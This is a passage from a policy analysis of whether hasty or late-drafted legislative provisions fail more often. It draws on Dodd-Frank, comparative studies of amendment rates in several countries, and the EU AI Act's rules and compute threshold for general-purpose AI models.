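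Section 939G abolished the exemption in one sentence, which said the rule "shall have no force or effect". The provision was not a late addition. The SEC had asked for comments on the idea in early October 2009. A House committee approved a bill containing it by 49 votes to 14 on 28 October, according to LegiScan's *US HB3890* (2009). Representative Kevin McCarthy tried and failed to have the sentence deleted that year.

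The clause took effect on 22 July 2010, the day after the president signed the act. In the week before, the credit rating agencies had announced that they would not consent to the use of their ratings. But another SEC rule required sellers of asset-backed bonds to disclose a rating if the sale depended on one. Sellers could not include a rating without the agency's consent, so they could not lawfully sell these bonds, and the public market for them stopped. Ford's lending company withdrew a planned sale of bonds backed by car loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

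The same day, SEC staff wrote to Ford Motor Credit that they would not recommend action against sellers who left the ratings out. *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (Cross, 2010) described this as a six-month transition. On 23 November the staff extended it "pending further notice" because the rating agencies still refused to consent (SEC, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC*, 2010).

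The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011), a letter to the SEC's chairman, objected that a staff reply to one company had suspended a requirement for a multi-trillion-dollar market. The SEC could have let the agencies and sellers agree on a price for the new liability, approved new agencies willing to accept it, or tried to write a formal exemption, which would have required it to give its reasons publicly. The staff reply did not change the law, so private investors could in theory still sue.

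The industry responded that the public market would have closed in January 2011 if the SEC had not extended its no-action letter, according to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*. Investors would then have had to buy in private sales, with fewer protections. That was a real danger, but the letter also left the rating agencies no reason to change their position. In January 2022, ten organisations and individuals were still asking the SEC to withdraw it, in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022).

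More drafting time alone would not have helped much. The rating agencies had suggested in December 2009 that they might refuse consent, so Congress had seven months' warning. It could have changed the disclosure rule at the same time or allowed a transition period, but it did neither. The clause depended on the cooperation of the companies it burdened, and they could block it by withholding consent.

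### The $50 billion threshold

Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve to supervise banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets more strictly than smaller ones. The larger groups had to pass yearly stress tests, which simulate a severe recession, and write plans for their own orderly bankruptcy. The $50 billion threshold was in the Senate's bill months before the conference.

Regulators as well as banks complained about the asset threshold. A regional bank that took deposits and made ordinary loans could cross it simply by growing, although its failure would do much less harm than that of a Wall Street firm. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of supervision, suggested raising the threshold to $100 billion. Barney Frank agreed that the existing threshold was too low. From 2015 he was a director of Signature Bank, which was approaching that threshold.

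In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank regulation to $250 billion, in an open vote on a banking bill that 16 Democratic senators supported. Banking groups below $100 billion left the stricter regime at once. Those between $100 billion and $250 billion left 18 months later, though the Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter standards to them. In 2019 it relaxed many of its rules for them.

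Silicon Valley Bank was in the middle group when it failed in March 2023, with about $209 billion in assets. Signature Bank failed two days later. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but also found that the looser rules had weakened supervision. Under the old rules, the bank would have had about 9 per cent less in easily sold assets than it needed in December 2022. This is only partial evidence against the higher threshold, because the bank lost money when rising interest rates cut the value of safe bonds, and the stress tests of those years mostly assumed falling rates. The Federal Reserve could also have used the power Congress had left it.

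A fixed number gives negotiators certainty. The meaning of "impair" in the Telecommunications Act had to be litigated, but the meaning of "$50 billion" did not. However, the number is only a proxy for risk, and it becomes outdated as prices rise and companies grow. It also gives companies just above or below the threshold a shared interest in moving it, and changing a figure is among the simplest amendments to draft.

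A number written into a statute stays the same unless legislators amend it. The 2018 law left the Durbin Amendment's $10 billion threshold unchanged. Negotiators can avoid having to choose between keeping an outdated figure and passing a new statute by letting a regulator adjust the number, as they did with the AI Act's computation threshold.

### Late rules

Most of Dodd-Frank could not work until agencies wrote detailed rules, and Congress set deadlines for many of them. The law firm Davis Polk found that two years after the act, the agencies had missed 136 of the 221 deadlines that had passed (*Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report*, 2012). They had missed 172 of 279 after three years, about the same share (*Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report*, 2013), and 127 of 280, or 45 per cent, after four (*Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report*, 2014). On 19 July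 2016, 61 of the 271 rules then due were still unfinished, including 32 that the agencies had not yet proposed (*Dodd-Frank Progress Report*, 2016).

These figures understate the delay because Davis Polk stopped counting a deadline as missed once the agency finished the rule, however late. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) gives the firm's projection for the first anniversary: 143 rules due from the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the bank regulators, and 30 finished, all after their deadlines.

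The deadlines were probably unrealistic, and Frank pointed out that the law had no penalty for missing them. Caution also caused some of the delay. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' power to nominate directors because the agency had not properly weighed the rule's costs, which gave other agencies a reason to slow down. But every extra year moved the decisions further from the crisis, and the banks were still following the writing of the Volcker rule after most of the public had stopped.

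### Romano and Coffee

Two law professors drew opposite lessons from this record. Roberta Romano of Yale argues that laws passed in a crisis are badly made and should expire. Her "iron law of financial regulation", as *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* summarises it, has four parts:

1. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong.
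2. It therefore adopts ready-made proposals that often do not fit the problem.
3. Markets change quickly and unpredictably, so the laws inevitably contain flaws.
4. The American system makes those flaws hard to correct.

Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* describes several long delays in changing financial laws. Congress took decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking that it had imposed in 1933, and eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one of the audit rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Romano also thinks Congress delegates so many decisions partly to avoid blame, since members can criticise the agency if a rule fails and take the credit if it works.

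Romano's main remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it after a review. She would also give regulators wider powers to grant exemptions and run small experiments. In *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024), she repeated the case for sunsets and tested whether crises lead to new and stricter laws.

John Coffee of Columbia accepts that crisis laws often have flaws, but thinks reform has no other chance. The financial industry normally dominates because it is small, rich and organised, while investors are numerous and scattered, and each has little reason to spend money on lobbying. A crisis briefly lets an ambitious politician organise investors. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) says that regulators then apply the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and legislators cut the law back. He calls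 this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He expects the flaws to disappear quickly in its second half, and worries more that the protection against a future crisis will go with them.

A sunset clause looks dangerous on this account because it would force supporters to win a second vote when the public has lost interest and the industry has recovered its strength. The industry would only have to block a bill, which is much easier in Congress than passing one. *Regulating in the Light* (Taub, 2015) instead proposed public hearings after a crisis, to use reformers' energy while it lasts.

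The Dodd-Frank clauses fit Coffee's cycle better than Romano's claim that crisis laws are hard to change. Congress narrowed section 716 after four and a half years and raised the supervision threshold after eight years, and SEC staff suspended section 939G in a day. But Romano is right that some flaws remain. Congress has not fixed the mismatch in the whistleblower clause, which hurts employees rather than companies. Whether Congress corrects a flaw seems to depend more on who it hurts than on how bad it is.

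The federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a small test of expiry dates in crisis laws. Congress had to renew it periodically. The renewal stalled in the Senate in the same week as the fight over swaps, and the programme lapsed at the end of 2014. Congress revived it 12 days later because insurers and property owners needed it. The expiry date had given Congress one more bill it had to pass, and that bill also made another change to Dodd-Frank, sparing farmers, airlines and other companies that hedge with swaps from rules on posting collateral.

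## Whether haste itself does the damage

People who blame haste for bad laws usually rely on three premises:

1. Legislators in a hurry write worse text.
2. Legislatures have to change bad text sooner than good text.
3. Negotiators write late provisions in a hurry.

If all three are true, late provisions should do worse than the rest of a law. The third is close to true by definition. Political scientists have tested the first two, mostly by counting errors and amendments. Their results support the argument much less than the famous cases do.

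### Corrected documents in the Senate

Congressional drafters readily cite lack of time as a cause of unclear wording, but mistakes are hard to count. *Legislative Error and the “Politics of Haste”* (Lewallen 2016) examines mistakes that were corrected in print. When a bill or committee report contains a mistake, Congress can issue a corrected edition, called a star print after the small black stars on its title page. The new edition replaces the old one entirely, even if only one word has changed. The study covers corrected committee reports from 1981 to 2012, all of which came from the Senate.

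Corrections were more common when one party controlled both houses, when a new party had just won the majority, when committee members were inexperienced and when committees had more work. In a 2017 article for a general audience, Lewallen estimated that control of both houses by one party raises the odds of an error by about 10 per cent. That is a small effect, since if 10 reports in 100 normally needed correcting, about 11 would under one-party control.

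The 2017 article also finds that errors rise when Congress cuts the budget of the Senate's Legislative Counsel, the office whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. This predictor has little to do with speed. Congress cut that budget by almost 14 per cent in 2013–14 and by another 11 per cent in December 2015.

Of these measures, workload is the closest to haste, since a busy committee has less time for each bill. A party that controls both houses may also move faster. But Lewallen did not measure how long anyone spent on a bill's text, and new majorities, inexperienced members and a shrinking drafting office all suggest a lack of skill at least as much as a lack of time.

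Drafting mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. In 2013 a House Republican proposed to fund the federal government with $967 million instead of $967 billion, and a year earlier the House had prepared to vote on a bill with "employment" in place of "unemployment". Mistakes like these are embarrassing but easy to catch. Lewallen gives a more harmful example, a revision of trademark law that turned a bulleted list into a paragraph, after which the law was no longer applied consistently across the country. The data don't cover conference committees, which write many late provisions.

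### Hungary's fast years

Hungary seems at first to confirm that parliaments soon have to change laws they pass quickly. *The Quality of Hungarian Legislation 1998-2012* (Czibik and Tóth, 2014) measured the time from the introduction of a bill to the publication of the law. The average was between 56 and 84 days under the governments of 1998 to 2010, and fell to 41 days after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010. Parliament amended 26 per cent of the laws published in 2011 within a year, and 22 per cent of those published in 2012. For laws published between the 2006 election and the end of 2009, the share never exceeded 10 per cent.

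Much else changed between the two periods being compared. The new Hungarian government had a two-thirds majority and replaced the constitution, which required many other laws to change. Individual members of parliament introduced 30 to 50 per cent of the new laws, up from 10 to 20 per cent, and such bills can skip the consultation that a ministry would normally carry out. So laws were passed faster and prepared less well at the same time.

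Politics seems to have mattered too. In early 2010, before the change of government, parliament published 41 laws, and it amended 7 of them (17 per cent) within a year. The outgoing government had spent an average of 84 days on each bill, longer than any other government in the study, so the change of government, rather than haste, probably led to the amendments.

Political scientists have since studied 738 Hungarian laws from 1990 to 2014 that parliament had amended before the next election, counting the passages changed in each. The average was about 25. They found no significant link between the time a bill took to pass and the number of later changes. Longer laws had more changes, and laws that needed a two-thirds majority had fewer. Bills from individual members did not differ significantly from those introduced by a government or committee, which counts against the suspicion that members'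 bills are worse.

All 738 laws had at least one amendment, so the result concerns how heavily parliament amended a law and leaves open whether a quick law is more likely to need amending at all. The count also stopped at the next election, so a law that parliament hurried through in its last months had little time to be amended and could look stable.

### Four countries compared

Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, tracked more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012. They followed each law month by month until it was first amended or until the end of 2012. By then the four parliaments had amended a little over a fifth of the laws.

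Their method estimates a hazard, the rate at which unamended laws get their first amendment in a given month. A hazard ratio compares this rate for two groups of laws that are otherwise alike, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 10 of every 1,000 unamended laws in one group get their first amendment in a month, a hazard ratio of 0.6 means that 6 of every 1,000 do so in the other group.

Brenner and Fazekas found that laws with an impact assessment had a 32 to 42 per cent lower rate of first amendment than laws without one (hazard ratios of 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the other factors they controlled for).

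Laws that spent longer in parliament had slightly *more* amendments. The ratio was 1.096 for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the number of days, because Brenner and Fazekas used the natural logarithm of days. The rate was therefore about 7 per cent higher for a bill that spent 200 days in parliament than for one that spent 100 (1.096^(ln 2) ≈ 1.07).

This is the opposite of what critics of haste would expect, but the evidence is weak. The result passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance, which chance alone would pass up to one time in ten. Given the margin of error, doubling the time could go with anything from a 1 per cent lower rate to a 15 per cent higher one.

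The average also hides large differences between countries. The table converts the separate hazard ratios into changes in the rate of first amendment.

| Country | Doubling the time in parliament | Having an impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| France | 4 per cent lower (not significant) | 50 per cent lower (weakly significant) |
| Hungary | 59 per cent higher | More than four times as high |
| Italy | 29 per cent lower | 72 per cent lower |
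| United Kingdom | 3 per cent lower (not significant) | 30 per cent higher (not significant) |

In Italy, laws that took longer to pass lasted longer, as critics of haste would predict. In Hungary, such laws were amended much sooner, and in the other two countries the time taken made no clear difference. The opposite results in Italy and Hungary count against a general rule that speed ruins laws.

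Contested bills probably explain part of the Hungarian result. A routine tax adjustment may pass in ten days and never be amended. A disputed pension reform may take 300 days, and its opponents may amend it after they win an election. If a parliament passes many bills of both kinds, the slow laws will be amended more even if the extra debate improved every one of them. Brenner and Fazekas mention this possibility and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

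Longer laws also had higher amendment rates in this study. Each additional thousand words was associated with a rate about 0.8 per cent higher, which compounds to about 50 per cent for an extra 50,000 words. Late bargaining is common in very long laws such as Dodd-Frank, which would attract amendments even if they were negotiated slowly.

### Ukraine in March 2022

The strongest figures suggesting that haste does damage come from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the Ukrainian parliament met under threat of shelling. It passed 51 laws in March 2022, most of which amended earlier ones. *Legislation At the Tank's Point*, an analysis by the Ukrainian think tank Agency for Legislative Initiatives, found that only 17 remained unchanged eighteen months later. Of the 27 laws passed in March 2021, parliament later amended only five.

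Some of the mistakes were plainly due to speed. One law amended an act on baby food that had ceased to be valid almost six months earlier. Parliament passed another law two days after it was registered. It was meant to replace words that did not appear in the law it amended, and the official text now carries a note that the change cannot be made. Parliament's own experts warned that a third bill wrongly allowed cases to be moved away from the national anti-corruption bureau. Parliament passed it anyway and had to deal with the problem in a separate law a month later.

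But the war is a rival explanation for most of the later changes. Rules for a country with enemy tanks outside its capital are likely to need revision once the tanks leave, however well drafted. The think tank also found that parliament amended almost a quarter of the 17 laws from March 2023 in less than six months. By then parliament was no longer in immediate danger, but the war continued. This suggests that the country's circumstances kept changing, though the think tank also thought the legislative process had not fully recovered. The March 2022 laws do show that extreme speed produces elementary errors, but not how many of the 34 changed laws had any.

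### EU laws agreed in early trilogues

The European Union offers a different test because it can pass a law by two routes. Parliament and the Council can strike a deal in trilogues before Parliament votes on its first formal position, or they can go on to a second or third reading. Critics have described the early deals as fast-track legislation that leaves ordinary members too little time to check what their negotiators have agreed.

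Toshkov and Rasmussen (2012), in *Time to Decide*, examined 899 proposals from July 1999 to July 2009. The first reading lasted 11.2 months on average for laws agreed early in trilogues, and 9.6 months for laws that went to a second reading. Toshkov and Rasmussen found that this difference disappeared when they allowed for a general lengthening of first readings after 2004. But among 45 important and disputed laws, first readings were about 55 per cent, or about six months, longer for the early agreements. The early deals still saved time overall because they skipped the later stages.

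So the negotiators of early deals apparently used some of the time they saved. But Toshkov and Rasmussen measured only the duration of the first reading, and negotiators can work on a file for a year and still write its most disputed article on the last night.

Pierce (2023), in *Trilogues in EU Legislation*, used software to compare the text of proposals with the text that emerged. Institutions tended to use trilogues for complex laws, and these laws changed as much before adoption as others did. Pierce also found that trilogues kept laws closer to the political position of the Commission's proposal. This is evidence against the idea that trilogue negotiators rewrite everything at speed, but the study does not cover what happened to the laws after adoption.

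Borghetto and Mäder (2014), in *EU law revisions and legislative drift*, asked why the EU institutions revise some laws soon after adoption but leave others unchanged for years. Their explanation is that decision-makers' preferences change, and Brenner and Fazekas report that the study found support for it. The explanation did not include how fast the institutions had passed each law.

A study that combined these approaches would follow early and late agreements for several years and compare what happened to them. It would be harder to do now than in 2009 because few slower laws remain for comparison. According to Bressanelli et al., the share of laws agreed at first reading rose from 28 per cent in the 1999–2004 Parliament to 85 per cent in the 2009–2014 Parliament.

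### What a count of amendments misses

All these studies measure how long whole laws took to pass, but the argument about late provisions concerns individual clauses. The GDPR would count as a very slow law, although its default age of 16 for children's consent appeared in the last days of negotiation. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights organisation, reports that one committee of Hungary's parliament regularly adds substantial last-minute amendments, avoiding consultation and detailed scrutiny. These studies would still measure a bill amended this way by its total time in parliament, even if the committee had rewritten its main section on the last day.

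An amendment is also a poor measure of failure. Congress narrowed section 716 of the Dodd-Frank Act because banks wanted it narrower, and people still disagree about whether the original was good policy. The Hungarian laws that needed a two-thirds majority were amended less, but that may only be because they were harder to amend. Brenner and Fazekas also found that a change in the governing party's political leaning raised the amendment rate by about 30 per cent for laws without an impact assessment. A new government often amends a law because the law does what the previous government intended.

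The opposite mistake is to treat an unamended clause as a success. Congress has never rewritten the "impair" test in the Telecommunications Act or section 939G of Dodd-Frank, and the EU never amended the Data Retention Directive before the Court of Justice annulled it. A researcher who only counted amendments would classify all three as stable.

These gaps weaken the statistics as evidence for or against the idea that haste itself does the damage. If haste mainly causes lawsuits, postponements and unworkable duties, the amendment counts would leave out most of the damage.

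### Why case histories exaggerate the danger

Case histories avoid these problems because they follow single clauses and record lawsuits and repeals. But the cases are a biased sample, because lawyers and journalists look into how a clause came about after it has gone wrong, and they remember a late-night negotiation if they find one.

Suppose a law has 200 disputed clauses, and negotiators settle 150 of them in the last week because people tend to settle at the deadline. If one clause in ten fails regardless of when it was written, 15 late clauses and 5 early ones will fail. The rush made no difference in this example, but someone who looks only at the failures may blame it because three-quarters of them date from the last week. Testing whether haste does damage requires comparing the failure rates of late and early clauses, which can't be calculated from a list of failures alone.

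The familiar examples of hasty lawmaking are skewed towards failures. Many people know of the Dangerous Dogs Act, but far fewer have heard of the late change from "an" to "another" in Section 230 or of the Volcker rule's 3 per cent limits, both of which have lasted.

The gap is hard to fill even with a complete list of hurried laws, as in New Zealand. Its parliament has only one chamber, and a committee normally examines each bill and takes evidence from the public. A government with a majority can skip that stage by declaring the bill urgent. McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee (2012), in *'Urgent' Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives*, counted every use of urgency from 1987 to 2010. Parliament used it at some stage for 830 bills, and 88 times the bill skipped the committee.

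The researchers also interviewed 19 people who had taken part in the process or watched it closely. In the interviews and parliamentary debates, people gave various examples of urgent bills they thought were flawed, and observers said parliament had often had to amend such bills later. But the researchers had not traced the later history of all the urgent bills, or compared them with ordinary ones. They concluded that without extensive further research they "cannot tell" whether urgency usually harms the quality of laws. They still objected to needless urgency on democratic grounds, because it denies the public a hearing whether or not the law turns out well.

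### Speed or preparation

Across the four countries that Brenner and Fazekas studied, laws with an impact assessment lasted longer, while the time a bill spent in parliament had a small and uncertain effect. In Lewallen's study, the likely causes of error included inexperience and a lack of professional drafters. The British law on anonymous witnesses, which passed quickly after a consultation, fits the same pattern. Legislators may be able to work quickly without much harm if somebody has already done the preparation.

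There are good reasons to doubt this explanation too. The United Kingdom had the most thorough impact assessments of the four countries, but they had no significant effect on first amendments there. In Hungary, assessed laws were amended far sooner, though only 31 of the 1,140 laws in that part of the study had an assessment. Governments choose which laws to assess, and may pick those with the widest effects or the most opponents. If so, the Hungarian result would reflect the choice of laws, and the more encouraging results in France and Italy might too.

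An impact assessment may also protect a law without improving it. Brenner and Fazekas suggest that an assessment may signal that experts made the law on technical grounds, which could discourage a later government from interfering with it. They recorded only whether an assessment existed, so one of a few pages counted the same as a detailed study. The Data Retention Directive shows that preparation does not guarantee success.

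The effects of haste and poor preparation are hard to separate because haste often causes poor preparation. Ministers who want a law within days have no time to consult, and Hungarian governments after 2010 cut both the time and the consultation. The most plausible reading of the statistics is that haste does damage mainly when it replaces preparation. A deadline that forces a choice between two well-studied options should do less harm than one that leads lawmakers to adopt a new, unstudied idea.

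If haste itself does the damage, late insertions should fail more often than late settlements, because legislators have had less time to prepare for them. None of these researchers compared the two. Someone could do so by using the successive drafts of American bills and the four-column tables from trilogues to date each clause, then following all of them, including those nobody has complained about. For now, the prediction rests on a few studies of whole laws and on cases that people remember because they went badly.

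## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in April 2021 and published an impact assessment with them. The chapter on general-purpose AI models took its present form in the last two months of the negotiations, and no impact assessment covered it. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it postponed the high-risk rules and left the general-purpose chapter almost unchanged.

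### From no chapter to two tiers

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on high-risk ones and left most of the rest alone. The impact assessment estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would count as high-risk. A company that trained a model for others to build on would have had almost no duties, though it was expected to cooperate with the companies that turned the model into a product.

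A model that can write essays, software and medical advice fits badly into such a scheme because it has no single use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the final deal, traces how the Council's position changed under successive presidencies. Slovenia's 2021 text explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France's text added a title that applied some of the high-risk duties to it. The Czech text, which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, kept that idea but left the details to a later Commission act because governments disagreed about them. A company could escape the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

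OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position. Parliament had not yet adopted its own, so it had time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", large models on which other companies build products. Developers would have had to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts. The duties would have been the same for all foundation models, regardless of how powerful the model was or how large its developer.

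In October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed two main levels of duty. Every developer would have to document its model, and developers of the most capable models would also have to test them and reduce their risks. Negotiators broadly accepted this approach at the trilogue of 24 October.

### The November objection

The agreement lasted about two weeks. On 10 November a technical meeting broke down because France, Germany and Italy no longer wanted binding rules for models. In a joint paper that month, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Companies would publish a description of each model and face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. France and Germany also had young companies to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

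*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* rejects the claim that rules for models abandon the Act's risk-based approach. It argues that some risks of a very capable model don't come from any single use, so a rule about those risks has to apply to the model. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Hacker (2023) also argued that correcting a fault once in the model costs less than correcting it a thousand times in the products built on it. He cited an estimate by The Future Society, a non-profit, that compliance would add about 1 per cent to the cost of developing a large model.

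The Commission and the Spanish presidency drafted a compromise, and the last trilogue opened on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. By the next morning the negotiators had agreed on the rules for general-purpose models. The rest of the session, which ended late on 8 December, was mostly about police use of AI, especially facial recognition. France continued to resist until 2 February 2024, when the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously.

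| Element | First appeared | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI | Council drafts of 2022 | Night of 6–7 December 2023 |
| Two levels of duty | Spanish plan, October 2023 | Same night |
| Code of practice as a way to comply | November 2023 | Same night |
| Threshold of 10^25 operations | Last weeks of the talks, with options from 10^21 to 10^26 | Same night |
| Definition of "systemic risk" | Last weeks of the talks | December 2023, with one important word changed before adoption |

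The institutions had argued about general-purpose AI for more than a year before they agreed on the chapter late in the negotiations. But the parts that determine which companies have the heavier duties, and how those companies comply, were only weeks old at the time.

### The open words

The final text puts the heavier duties on models "with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale from the model to the products built on it. High-impact capabilities are ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

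In the December version, the definition of systemic risk required both a significant impact on the market because of the model's reach and actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The adopted text replaced "and" with "or", so either is enough. A model with few users can therefore meet the definition if it could help someone build a weapon.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model that met the definition in 2024 may not meet it two years later. And if a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, it is unclear whether harms that weaker models also cause, such as biased answers, can count. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raised this question before the final text was public.

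The articles also don't list the dangers a company has to test for. The list came later, mostly from the code of practice. By August 2026 it included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

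A second vague phrase applies to every general-purpose model, whose developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Authors and publishers wanted to know whether companies had copied their work, the companies wanted to keep their sources secret, and both sides could accept "sufficiently". Hacker asked for a clear statement that developers need not list every item, which would be far too expensive. The Act now includes a recital under which the summary should be broad in scope and not technically detailed.

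The Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025, but many developers gave only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A year later, this phrase led to one of the first formal uses of the Commission's powers.

### What 10^25 means

A company can argue for years about "systemic risk", so the negotiators added a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers).

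Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which sustains 8 × 10^14 operations a second:

1. Together, the chips perform 10,000 × 8 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second.
2. Reaching 10^25 takes 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 million seconds.
3. That is about fourteen and a half days.

With 100,000 such chips, the company would pass the threshold in about 35 hours. It can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages, because pre-training, fine-tuning and producing artificial training data all count. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The EU's 2022 law on large digital platforms gives companies a similar right.

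### Why the negotiators chose it

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea of regulating by computation to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. A well-known paper of July 2023 suggested 10^26 operations as an example threshold, and several American bills later used that figure. The main advantage of computation is that a company can calculate it before training starts. Tests of what a model can do were expensive in 2023, and researchers disagreed about what the tests measured.

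The European Commission explains the exact figure only briefly. The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and reaching it cost tens of millions of euros at 2024 prices, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). TechCrunch reported that officials at a briefing after the deal called it an initial threshold and said the negotiators had not discussed whether any existing model would exceed it. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of capturing the leading models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.

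Two days after the deal, Hacker objected that the 10^25 threshold was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted 10^24, which would have included GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, because he thought such models already posed safety and cybersecurity risks that companies should not manage alone. He urged the Commission itself to lower the threshold.

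A different objection is that a fixed number goes out of date, as the $50 billion threshold in American bank supervision did. As chips get cheaper, more companies pass the AI Act's threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold can match older ones above it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best American models on many tests. Training the model it was built on took about 3 × 10^24 operations by outside estimates, less than a third of the EU threshold.

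By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. The number at the end of 2026 must be considerably higher, since the leading companies have kept training larger models. A precise count is difficult because few developers publish their training computation, so outsiders have to estimate it from chips, time and cost.

The negotiators expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to change it by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on test results, the number of users or the tools the model can operate. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the law in force on 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces. By then the number of models above it had grown from a handful to dozens.

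### A code written by experts

The Act gives developers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and the equipment they run on against attack. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes instead of binding duties. They got part of what they wanted, because the final law imposes binding duties but lets companies use a code to meet them. A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

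The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from about a thousand participants, and submitted it on 10 July, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Companies had 23 days to study it before their duties began on 2 August. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is the longest, and only developers of models with systemic risk need it.

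That last chapter contains commitments that the negotiators did not put in the articles. For example, Hacker had wanted outsiders to help test the most capable models. The article requires testing but does not say who must do it, and a recital mentions independent testers only as a possibility. Under the code, signatories generally have to bring in independent evaluators unless they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or can't find anyone qualified.

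More than two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

The Commission added guidelines on 18 July 2025. Under these, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. An earlier working paper had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A company using the 10,000 chips in the example would reach 10^23 operations in about three and a half hours.

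The guidelines also addressed a concern Hacker had raised in December 2023, that a small company adapting someone else's model would have to meet all the original developer's duties. Under the guidelines, this normally happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the adaptation would have to use more than 10^25.

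The guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out. The guidelines on zero-rating did not bind the courts either, and the Court eventually went further than they did.

### The postponement of the older rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a law to simplify the AI Act, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026. It gave companies 16 more months to prepare for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems and 12 more for those on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

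| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First proposed | April 2021 | Council drafts of 2022; present form December 2023 |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Who writes the technical detail | European standards bodies | Independent experts and the Commission |
| Who enforces | Mostly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Original dates | August 2026 and August 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
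| Dates after the amendment | December 2027 and August 2028 | Unchanged |

The amending law's only change to the core articles on general-purpose models was to delete the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Hacker had called this provision "an excellent development", but the Act never explained what general validity would mean for a company that hadn't signed, and the Commission never used the power. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), codes have limited legal effect and approval was not strictly necessary. Companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

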